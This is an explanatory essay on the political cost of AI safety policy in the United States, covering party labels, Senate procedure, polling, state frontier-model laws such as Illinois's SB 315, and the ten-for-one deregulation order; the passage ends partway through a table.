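# The political cost of AI safety policy: deregulation, competition with China and party labels

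## What is the political cost of an AI safety policy?

An AI safety policy is a government measure for reducing serious harm from advanced AI systems, such as testing before release, incident reporting, audits, security duties or liability for damage. Congress has discussed such measures since 2023, but the United States still has no federal law that makes developers submit their most advanced models to testing. Some of the resistance is about the content of the measures, such as whether the tests would catch anything or how long they would delay useful products. A measure can also lose support for reasons unrelated to its content, because it seems to break a promise to cut regulation, help China compete with the United States, or belong to the other party.

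The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows the problem fairly well. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), bar commercial deployment of a model until it meets the programme's safety criteria. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Almost a year later, its sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The Speaker of the House had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November election, and President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying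 humanity a "HOAX". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a separate safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had also stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

Voters are probably not the cause of this. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, as the Star-Telegram reported in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. An advocacy group has an interest in such a result, but academic pollsters got a similar one. In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) showed 1,202 adults the best arguments on both sides and then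 asked whether AI programs should have to pass a government test before use. 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats said they should. Although that question concerned AI that makes decisions in hiring, banking or health care, which is not quite what Hawley and Blumenthal have in mind, majorities in both parties support the idea of a test before release.

### Who pays, and in what form

The political cost of a policy is the votes, money, allies or progress on other goals that a politician or party loses by supporting or opposing it. This differs from the economic cost, which is the money and time that a rule takes from developers and their customers, and from unpopularity, which is only the number of people who dislike the policy.

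A Senate vote on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, shows that a policy's political cost can be very different from its economic cost. In September 2026 the Senate took up a bill from Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a tight race for re-election. The bill required utility regulators to *consider* charging large power users for the grid upgrades they need, so its direct economic cost was close to nothing. The House had passed it 417 to 3, but it failed in the Senate. According to the Associated Press, in *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026), Democrats thought the bill was too weak and knew that passing it could help Husted keep his seat. Neither an estimate of compliance costs nor an opinion poll would have shown this political cost to Democrats of voting yes.

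The political cost of an AI safety policy falls most obviously on legislators. They can lose votes at the general election, draw a challenger from their own party, lose donors, or anger a leader whose help they need on other matters. They may also have to make concessions. According to PBS, in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, when Cruz tried to save a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, he offered Senator Marsha Blackburn language to protect child safety and a Tennessee law on musicians' voices, but she still backed out.

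For a president, the loss is often damage to other goals. The Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that Trump regards the AI industry as vital to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. A testing law that he believed would slow the industry would therefore set back those goals, whether or not voters approved of it. An agency can lose its mandate, staff or budget when a new president dislikes its work. An advocacy group can lose access if people in one party's offices come to see it as an arm of the other party.

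Companies can also face political consequences for their safety policies. In 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic, a leading AI developer, a supply chain risk. According to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), the designation followed a dispute over the Defense Department's demand to use Anthropic's systems without restrictions, including for surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. This is one side's account, since Warner is a Democrat and a critic of the decision.

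Opposing restrictions can also hurt politicians. The Republican Senate campaign committee warned in a memo that data centres were the "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to CBS News, in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

### The rules of American lawmaking

A federal law needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote, and Husted's bill, which had 57 supporters, did not pass.

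Senators can skip the whole procedure by asking for unanimous consent, but then a single objection can stop them. Objections blocked two AI bills this way in September 2026. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" in advanced models. Another Republican, Rand Paul of Kentucky, objected that such an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, as Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Two weeks later Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Neither objection proves that the bill lacked 60 votes, because the Senate did not hold a vote.

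A president can also act alone, through an executive order, which instructs federal agencies. Orders are quick to issue and just as quick to undo, since the next president needs only another order. Joe Biden's order of 2023 told agencies to report on their use of AI and to adopt testing protocols. Trump promised during his campaign to repeal it, as Sahu and Mohanty (2024) recalled in *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?*, and did so soon after he returned to office. They expected the repeal as part of a *deregulation agenda*, a governing programme that treats fewer and lighter rules as a goal in itself. Under such an agenda a safety rule starts with a mark against it before anyone has read it. (Had Congress passed Biden's order as a law, repeal would normally have needed 60 Senate votes, so the threshold that makes a safety law hard to pass would also have protected it.)

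In a primary, voters choose their party's candidate for the general election. Where one party nearly always wins the seat, the primary effectively decides who holds it, so a legislator there has more to fear from a primary rival endorsed by the party leader than from the other party. Supporting a bill can therefore put a legislator's seat at risk even if the bill is popular in the state as a whole.

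States pass their own AI laws, which creates a further fight over *preemption*, where a federal measure blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that a draft under negotiation in the Senate in September 2026 would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on certain risks from AI models. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only weaker state laws, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Including preemption in a federal safety bill changes its political cost, because it may win over a Republican who dislikes a patchwork of state laws but lose a Democrat whose own state has a stricter law.

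### Parties and their labels

*Party coding* is the perception, among the public or elites, that a policy belongs to one party, whatever the policy contains. A *party cue* is information about which party or leader supports a policy, which people use as a shortcut in judging it. The bill that Cruz stopped had three sponsors, all Democrats (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Someone who knows only this, and that a Republican objected, has received a party cue. Using the shortcut is reasonable, since hardly anyone has time to read the bill and a party's position carries some information about whether its voters would like the contents. It becomes a problem when the party label affects people's judgment more than the contents do.

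Political scientists distinguish *elite polarization*, which is division between the parties' politicians, donors and activists, from *mass polarization*, which is division between their voters. There is little mass polarization on AI, at least in answers to general questions. In a Vanderbilt University poll of March 2026, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, as Axios reported in *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). There is elite polarization, but Republicans also disagree among themselves. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules and many Republicans in Congress stress competition with China, yet Hawley wants companies to be liable for the damage their AI agents do, and two Republicans took opposite sides in the kill-switch dispute. In *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (2024), Mehlman and Perault described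 the main division as one between optimists and sceptics about regulation, with members of both parties on each side.

*Issue ownership* is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better or cares about it more. A party gains when voters think about an issue it owns, and its rival has less reason to help pass a bill that the owner will take credit for. Some Democrats want to own AI safety. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper urged the candidates for Democratic leader to treat the next two years as an audition on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). If the public comes to trust Democrats more on AI safety, Republican legislators may find AI safety bills harder to support.

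How much any of this affects elections depends on *salience*, which is how much an issue weighs in voters' decisions, regardless of which side they take. Politicians can oppose a position that 80% of voters share without losing votes if none of those voters bases their vote on it. In one exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. That figure is high, but the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of rogue AI would give the same answer.

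### An invented vote

Apart from the seat numbers, this example is invented. Before the November 2026 election Republicans held 53 Senate seats to the Democrats' 47, as Scripps News recorded in *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Suppose that all 47 Democrats back a testing bill and that each Republican backs it with probability 0.40. The expected number of votes is

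47 + 53 × 0.40 = 68.2,

which clears 60 with room to spare. Now suppose the bill picks up a Democratic label, with no change to its text, and the probability falls to 0.15:

47 + 53 × 0.15 = 54.95.

The bill fails, although about 55 senators, a majority, still support it. The label has cost it around 13 Republicans.

The tipping point is 13 Republican votes out of 53, or a probability of about 0.25. A bill that started at 0.60 could lose the same 25 points and still get about 66 votes. Whether a bill passes therefore depends on how much support it had to spare as well as on the size of the label's effect.

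If every senator decided independently, the chance of reaching 60 votes would drop from over 99% to about 5%. But senators watch each other and their leaders and tend to vote in blocs, so both figures are too extreme.

According to Lau and colleagues, the election gave Democrats a 56–44 Senate majority from January 2027. With the same invented probabilities, the bill would now pass either way, with about 74 votes without the label and about 63 with it. But Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. If he vetoed the bill and all 100 senators voted, supporters would need 67 votes to override him, so the label would again decide the outcome.

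### Five kinds of evidence

Nobody knows the real values of those probabilities. Researchers have five main ways to get at the size of a political cost.

Opinion polls measure which side people take, but the results depend heavily on the question. In a June 2026 Verasight survey, 89% of adults supported independent review of AI systems before deployment (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026), but people approve of a policy more readily when the question mentions no drawback. A *trade-off question* makes respondents choose between two goods, such as safety and a lead over China. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, and 80% said it should, while 9% preferred speed. In a Fox News poll that named China in the option for speed, respondents favoured caution by about 8 to 2 (Balara, 2025). Trade-off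 questions are closer to a real campaign, in which opponents will tell voters about the drawback. Ordinary polls cannot show how the 80% would respond if a party leader told supporters to oppose the rules.

To measure the effect of a party label, researchers run experiments that vary it. They describe the same policy to everyone, but tell one group that Democrats support it, another that Republicans do, and a third nothing about who supports it. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, any systematic difference in support comes from the label. This is the cleanest evidence on party cues, but it has limits. The third group may guess the sponsor anyway, and one sentence in a survey is very different from months of argument on television. The respondents are also voters, whereas the 0.40 and 0.15 in the example apply to senators.

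Candidate-choice experiments come close to measuring the electoral part of political cost. Respondents choose between two invented candidates whose party, background and positions researchers vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much support a candidate gains or loses by favouring AI testing when everything else stays equal. But respondents see the candidates' positions on AI, which they might never learn in a real election, so these experiments probably overstate the effect of obscure issues.

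Roll calls, the recorded votes of legislators, record real choices with consequences, but they are easy to misread. Someone who saw only the Senate vote on Husted's bill would conclude that Democrats oppose making data centres pay for their electricity, when their leader's complaint was that the bill made payment optional. Leaders choose which bills get a vote, sometimes to embarrass the other side. Bills that never reach the floor leave no roll call, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was still waiting for a floor vote when its sponsors wrote to their leaders.

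Election results and campaign spending come closest to measuring the full political cost, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. Husted lost by 45.2% to 50%, and his record on data centres may have contributed. Democrats also took seven Republican seats that night, including ones in Kansas and Texas, and Trump himself suggested that the war with Iran and higher fuel costs had hurt his party, as the Financial Express reported in *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). One defeat can't show how much each of these factors mattered. Comparing many races can show more, provided the comparison accounts for how each seat would have voted anyway. Spending is hard to interpret because donors send money to close races, so a candidate who loses after heavy spending by an AI group may already have been in trouble.

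## How did AI safety policy come to be associated with one party?

In the hypothetical Senate vote, a testing bill came to be seen as Democratic although nobody had changed its text. Something similar seems to have happened to AI safety as a whole between 2023 and 2025, but more slowly and partly because of the policies' content. The process is easiest to see in state legislatures, which were passing AI laws before 2023.

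### What makes a new issue partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They argue that AI was fairly bipartisan in those years because it was new. Neither party had a set position on it, no committee had clear responsibility for it, and most lobbies had not taken a side. It became partisan when part of the debate resembled an older dispute in which legislators already knew where their party stood.

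They identify four such triggers. The first is how a bill's supporters define the problem. A bill against racial discrimination by algorithms revives the parties' argument about race, while a bill against secret algorithms mostly doesn't. The second is the policy tool, since a legal duty enforced by a regulator raises the question of how big government should be, which a simple notice to consumers avoids. The third is which stakeholders testify. If insurers are on one side and civil rights groups on the other, legislators can guess which side is theirs without studying the bill. The fourth is the policy area, such as policing or employment, because each area has its own committees, lobbyists and long-running disputes.

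Idaho's 2019 law covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, at first wanted to require proof that such software was free of bias. In committee, one legislator disputed that the bias existed, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers called it a theoretical worry compared with the real unfairness of the bail system. Chaney then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. The amended bill dropped the requirement to prove fairness and opened the documents behind the software to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously. It helped that bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail, had worked on the text and lobbied for it.

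In Illinois the change ran the other way, from bipartisan support to some Republican opposition. A 2019 bill, passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Under an amendment two years later, employers who let AI alone decide whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and one Republican defended it as a minimal burden, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

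The sharpest contrast is between two Colorado bills. The first, in 2021, addressed discrimination in insurers' use of AI in pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against it or asked for drastic changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a facial recognition bill won over some Republicans, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill, even though it paused purchases by police and public schools, a heavier restriction than the insurance bill's self-testing and reporting. Six academics testified in favour, and the only two opponents were from a security trade association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience.

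The strictness of the policy tool didn't predict the party split in Colorado. The definition of the problem and the choice of witnesses look more important there, but they changed together, and a handful of cases is too few to separate their effects. The sample probably also makes the period look more cooperative than it was, because the researchers studied only bills that became law and so left out any that died in a party fight.

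### Officials' views before Biden's order

Jacobson and colleagues emailed the survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. People who answer a survey about AI policy are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the results are a rough guide to the views of legislators as a whole.

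Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Seventy-three percent, when asked to choose, said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than a problem that would be easy enough to address. A law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, the item closest to today's AI safety bills, had 45% support, again with no significant difference between the parties.

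Democrats and Republicans did differ on how to act. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted less formal oversight, and 8% wanted industry to regulate itself. If everyone in the sample answered, these figures come from about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the true gap in support for formal regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points from sampling error alone. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. This is a bad sign for AI safety policy in particular, because testing advanced models requires funding for expert staff.

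Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat may vote for a notice requirement as a first step because nothing stronger can pass, while a Republican may vote for it because it implicitly approves the use of AI and might head off something stronger. The two would disagree as soon as someone proposed audits or penalties. On this view, early bipartisanship on AI was partly due to how little the bills required.

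*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of how opinion was changing. It reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose in both parties, but far more among Republicans, so the gap between the parties shrank from 32 points to 16.

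| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | Jacobson and colleagues, state legislators, 2021–22 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | Jacobson and colleagues |
| Prefer formal regulation of AI | 67% | 38% | Jacobson and colleagues |
| Risks of AI in policing outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% | Jacobson and colleagues |
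| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% | Jacobson and colleagues |
| Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | Hatz and colleagues, local officials, 2022 |
| Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | Hatz and colleagues, local officials, 2023 |

Among local officials too, the parties disagreed less about what AI would do than about what government should do. Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy, including rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". Because that item combined safety and fairness, a Republican who wanted the first but distrusted the second could not say so. Still, AI regulation would have become less partisan if the trend among local officials had continued, but a president took up the subject a few months after the second survey wave.

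### When a president takes up an issue

Frances Lee (2008), in *Dividers, not uniters*, examined partisanship in the Senate from 1981 to 2004 and argued that presidential leadership tends to deepen party disagreement on the issues a president champions. In her account, the president is a party's most visible leader, so when a president gets a bill passed, members of the president's party tend to benefit because voters see their side as succeeding. Members of the other party gain little and may be worse off, which gives them a reason to oppose the bill even if they don't object to its contents.

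Presidents may pick issues that already divide the parties, in which case their attention would be a result of party conflict rather than its cause. Lee discusses this objection in an appendix to her book, *Beyond Ideology*. It is weaker than usual for AI, because the party gap that existed before Biden acted was narrowing among local officials.

Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. According to Defense One (2024), it required developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could also be used for harm, to share safety test results with the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. By the following summer it had also led to guidance on the government's own use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a rule applying non-discrimination requirements to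 AI in health programmes. The order combined a legal duty on companies with a concern about discrimination, both of which had divided state legislators, and a Democratic president had issued it shortly before an election year.

In July 2024 the Republican Party put Trump's promise to repeal the order in its platform, which called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Fortune (2024) reported that the platform instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform didn't say whether a Republican administration would still want to see the test results. AI was not a top concern for voters at the time, so the pledge was probably aimed more at donors, activists and technology investors than at the general public.

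Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at a free-market think tank, blamed Biden. In a statement quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he said the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum in Congress. His account fits Lee's theory well, but the timing is not quite right. In 2024, after Biden had signed the order, House leaders of both parties appointed an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats. All 24 members signed on to its 85 recommendations at the end of the year, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Cooperation in Congress therefore continued for at least a year after Biden signed the order, and the worse damage to it seems to have come later.

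### The label hardens in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and signed a replacement three days later, as GovCIO Media (2025) reported. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Because the revocation covered Biden's whole order, it also ended the duty to share test results with the government. A Republican who disliked the parts about discrimination but wanted the government to see the tests now had to ask a Republican president to restore a requirement he had just abolished as part of a Democrat's order.

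In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he noted had been the title of an earlier conference. A Conservative government had hosted that conference, the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023, which suggests that AI safety is not inherently a left-wing cause. Hausenloy (2025), an independent AI policy researcher, described Vance's speech as a balancing act that promised deregulation for the technology industry, toughness toward America's adversaries and a central place for American workers.

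The administration then changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing advanced models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hausenloy had described the institute's job as evaluating AI systems for national security, a task many Republicans support. The administration kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name, so by then the word itself seems to have been a large part of the problem.

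In July 2025 Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI". AfroTech reported that the order required federal agencies to use only language models that follow "Unbiased AI Principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The administration was therefore willing to use government purchasing to set conditions on how AI models behave, at least when it wanted the result. By then the parties disagreed about which harms the government should prevent as well as how much it should regulate.

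The dispute also became personal in October 2025, when David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on social media of pursuing "regulatory capture" by stoking fear. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they cover, for instance by setting requirements that a rich company can meet but a start-up can't. The later fight over military use put Anthropic, the company best known for its concern with safety, in open conflict with a Republican government.

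Critics on the right have been just as suspicious of the people who fund AI safety work. Much of the early money came from Effective Altruists, whose movement tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. The movement's largest AI safety donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has also given heavily to Democratic campaigns. Hausenloy reports that investors and companies who want few restrictions on AI development, whom he calls accelerationists, liken Effective Altruists' warnings to the environmental campaigns that they blame for crippling nuclear power. He also writes that Effective Altruists' lobbying influenced the Biden administration. This gave people who already distrusted that administration a strong reason to associate AI safety with Democrats, whatever the merits of testing.

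### The critics' own reasons

Some of the opposition to AI safety policy goes beyond a reaction to its supporters. A month after Trump's election, two well-connected critics set out their case in Timothy Lee's podcast interview *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*. Jon Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America. Dean Ball, Lee's co-host, was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

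Ball complained that the Biden administration had "overloaded" the term AI safety, which had come to include anti-discrimination work that Republicans saw as part of a progressive social agenda. Askonas added that Biden's order had set up officials across the government to spread this wider idea of safety, including work on misinformation, which many Republicans regard as a euphemism for censorship. The order's contents support at least the claim about discrimination. Even Hausenloy, who takes the risk of losing control of advanced AI seriously, was dismayed that Vice President Kamala Harris had called bias and misinformation "existential" threats.

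Addressing bias and dangerous models in the same order can be defended, because a biased system that wrongly denies people medical care does them serious harm, and a government can deal with both problems at once. But the combination also allowed Republican politicians to reject the whole order over the part least popular in their party, and the testing provisions were rejected with it.

Askonas also had an objection that unbundling wouldn't address. He distinguished two meanings of controlling AI. Some people want systems that do what their users tell them and don't produce nasty surprises, which he considers a legitimate technical problem. Others want institutions to control the technology by deciding who may develop it and how, which he found "terrifying". His milder example was nuclear power, where he thinks regulators set up to deal with real dangers ended up destroying the industry.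 This objection applies to licensing, and perhaps to mandatory testing, even in a bill that never mentions race or misinformation.

The third complaint is about regulatory capture. On the podcast, Askonas repeated the investor Marc Andreessen's account of a private meeting in which Biden officials told him not to bother investing in open-source AI, because the government would allow only a few companies to build such systems. The account is one-sided and second-hand, but Askonas thought it helped explain why Andreessen endorsed Trump. Askonas was also suspicious of Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, a California safety bill. Musk may have been concerned about safety, or he may have wanted to hamper rivals based in the state.

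The fear of regulatory capture is reasonable, since compliance costs burden small companies more. But critics of regulation have commercial interests too. Hausenloy reports that the technology giants spent a record $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and that Meta and Nvidia were among the companies pressing for fewer restraints. A company's interest is a reason to read its proposals carefully, whether it wants more regulation or less, but it doesn't show whether a particular audit rule would protect incumbents. An exemption for small developers would remove much of the worry.

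Ball and Askonas were also less hostile to safety research than their reputation as opponents might suggest. Askonas thought that federal science agencies could play "a very positive role" in it, preferably under a different name. Ball believed that safety advocates had misjudged their strength after ChatGPT appeared, when some proposals would have required licences for models or made it a crime to publish them openly. He also thought that these advocates would have had about as much influence over a Republican president at the time. If he is right, safety policy became associated with Democrats in large part because a Democrat happened to be president in late 2022. That is a guess about what would have happened, but it is consistent with the surveys, in which officials from both parties had some concern about the risks.

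### How members of Congress divide

In 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS used public statements and bills to classify members of Congress as generally positive towards AI, generally critical or mixed. She found enough evidence to classify 256 members, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

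The label seems to fit here, and members of both parties told Mathur so. Troy Downing, a Republican from Montana, said that Democrats want "a heavier hand in regulation" while he wants a more permissive approach. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, dated the change to Trump's choice of a hands-off approach at the start of his term, which he said "really set things back in Congress". This is the effect that Frances Lee described, here produced by a Republican president. Republicans who back a testing law now risk embarrassing their own president, while Democrats who back his position help a rival.

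Mathur's categories, however, measure something broader than support for AI safety policy. She tended to count members as positive if they wanted faster permits for data centres, and as critical if they wanted to protect state AI laws. A senator who wanted both more data centres and compulsory testing of the models that run in them would be hard to place on a single scale. Mathur worked from public statements and called her method inherently subjective. She couldn't classify about half of Congress, and those members may well have weaker views than the rest.

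When Mathur emailed every member to check her results, many Democrats were uncomfortable with their side of the division, while Republicans were comfortable with theirs. So many Democrats' offices protested at the word "critical" that she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". One was Dave Min of California, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't deal with AI, but now sent a statement that also praised its exciting innovations. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its boss was *very* positive. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, pointed Mathur to the large sums that AI interests were spending on the election. Some Democrats also share the worry about falling behind China.

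The parties are not divided on every AI issue. The House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which bars the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. None of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation, and a few Republicans, such as Hawley, are among the industry's harshest critics.

### Votes on frontier AI laws in the states

By July 2026 three states had laws on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three are Democratic laws in the sense that Democrats controlled the legislature and a Democratic governor signed them. But a Democratic majority can pass a bill without Republican votes, so the passage of the laws in California and New York is little evidence of whether Republicans there objected.

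Illinois's SB 315 imposes substantial requirements on large AI developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, they must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, undergo an independent audit every year and report critical safety incidents. The bill also protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties, but it gives private citizens no right to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the first in any state.

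The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 of the 19 Republican senators and 32 of the 40 Republican representatives must have voted for it. The Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, signed on as chief co-sponsors.

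Republican support for SB 315 is hard to reconcile with the theory of pseudo-consensus. If Republicans only supported light rules, the bill's annual audits and penalties should have driven them away. Five years earlier, some Republicans in the same state had voted against an unenforced requirement to report hiring statistics. But that proposal was about race, and some opponents saw it as a burden on small businesses, whereas SB 315 was about catastrophes and its main duties fall on a few very large companies. The comparison suggests that Republican legislators care about what a rule is for and who has to comply with it, not just how many duties it contains.

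Republicans also helped shape the bill. Curran had complained in committee that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported that later amendments specified who may carry out audits and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. Senate Republicans had asked for changes, as had the state's emergency management agency, a group called Secure AI, and Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of regulatory capture. TechNet, an industry association, still objected that there were no national standards for an auditor to apply, but it persuaded few legislators to vote no.

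Sponsorship of the bill was more divided by party than the votes were. Only 3 of its 59 sponsors in the House and 8 of its 32 in the Senate were Republicans, and seven of those eight added their names after the Senate had already passed it. Taking the lead on a bill is harder than voting for it when it is certain to pass or joining at the end, and Democrats did most of the leading.

Distance from Washington probably also helped. Members of Congress share in their president's successes and failures far more directly than state legislators do. Trump had not made opposing SB 315 a test of loyalty in Illinois, so the state's Republicans could judge an audit rule without seeming to vote against him. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would need votes from Republican senators, who don't have that freedom.

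## Why does a deregulation agenda make safety rules costly?

President Trump has promised fewer regulations, and an AI safety rule would add one, whichever party proposes it. The procedures of his deregulation agenda make such a rule harder for an agency to issue, and his supporters may treat it as a broken promise. People who dislike regulation may also start to doubt that the danger is real, because accepting that it is would mean accepting more regulation.

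### The ten-for-one order

On 31 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). An agency that proposes a new regulation must name at least ten existing ones for repeal, and the savings from those repeals must cover the new rule's costs. The order counts guidance documents, policy statements and agreements between agencies as regulations, so an agency can't avoid these conditions by issuing a requirement as guidance.

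Two months later, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) limited the requirement to "significant" actions that cost more than nothing. Jeffrey Clark was then acting head of OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. An action can be significant for its economic effect or because it raises new legal or policy questions, as the first federal testing rule for AI models almost certainly would. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, must also comply.

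Suppose, as an invented example, that the Commerce Department wanted ten AI developers to report the results of their safety tests, and that this would cost each of them $2 million a year for ten years. The department would have to do the following:

1. Get the rule onto the Unified Regulatory Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, or obtain written approval from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office.
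2. Convert the future costs into a present value at a discount rate of 7% a year. Twenty million dollars a year for ten years comes to about $140 million.
3. Find ten repeals or relaxations of other rules that together save at least $140 million. Ten trivial repeals would meet the number but not the savings, and one large repeal would do the reverse.
4. Stay within the total cost that OMB allows the department's rules to add that year, which may be below zero.
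5. Send the rule to OIRA for review.

OIRA normally has 90 days to review a rule, with one possible extension of 30 days, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025). That memo cut the limit to 14 days for repeals and 28 days for other deregulatory actions, according to a summary by IHMM, which certifies hazardous-materials managers. A repeal can therefore get through review much faster than a new rule.

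The ten repeals don't have to concern AI. A cabinet department counts as a single agency, so Commerce could repeal outdated paperwork rules in an unrelated bureau. It could also use surplus repeals from earlier years, or ask OMB for permission to use another agency's. A small agency with few rules to repeal would therefore find it harder to issue an AI rule than a large department that has already repealed many.

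A bigger problem for safety rules is that the offset counts costs but not benefits. Even if the reporting rule prevented a $5 billion accident, Commerce would still have to find $140 million in savings elsewhere. Under Clark's guidance, agencies still weigh a rule's benefits against its costs in the ordinary review, but if the rule passes, they must also offset its costs by repealing other rules. This is particularly hard on safety rules because nearly all of their value comes from preventing harm.

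An agency has several ways around the order, though the exemptions for emergencies and legal deadlines usually only postpone the repeals:

| Exemption | Condition | Does the agency still owe repeals? |
|---|---|---|
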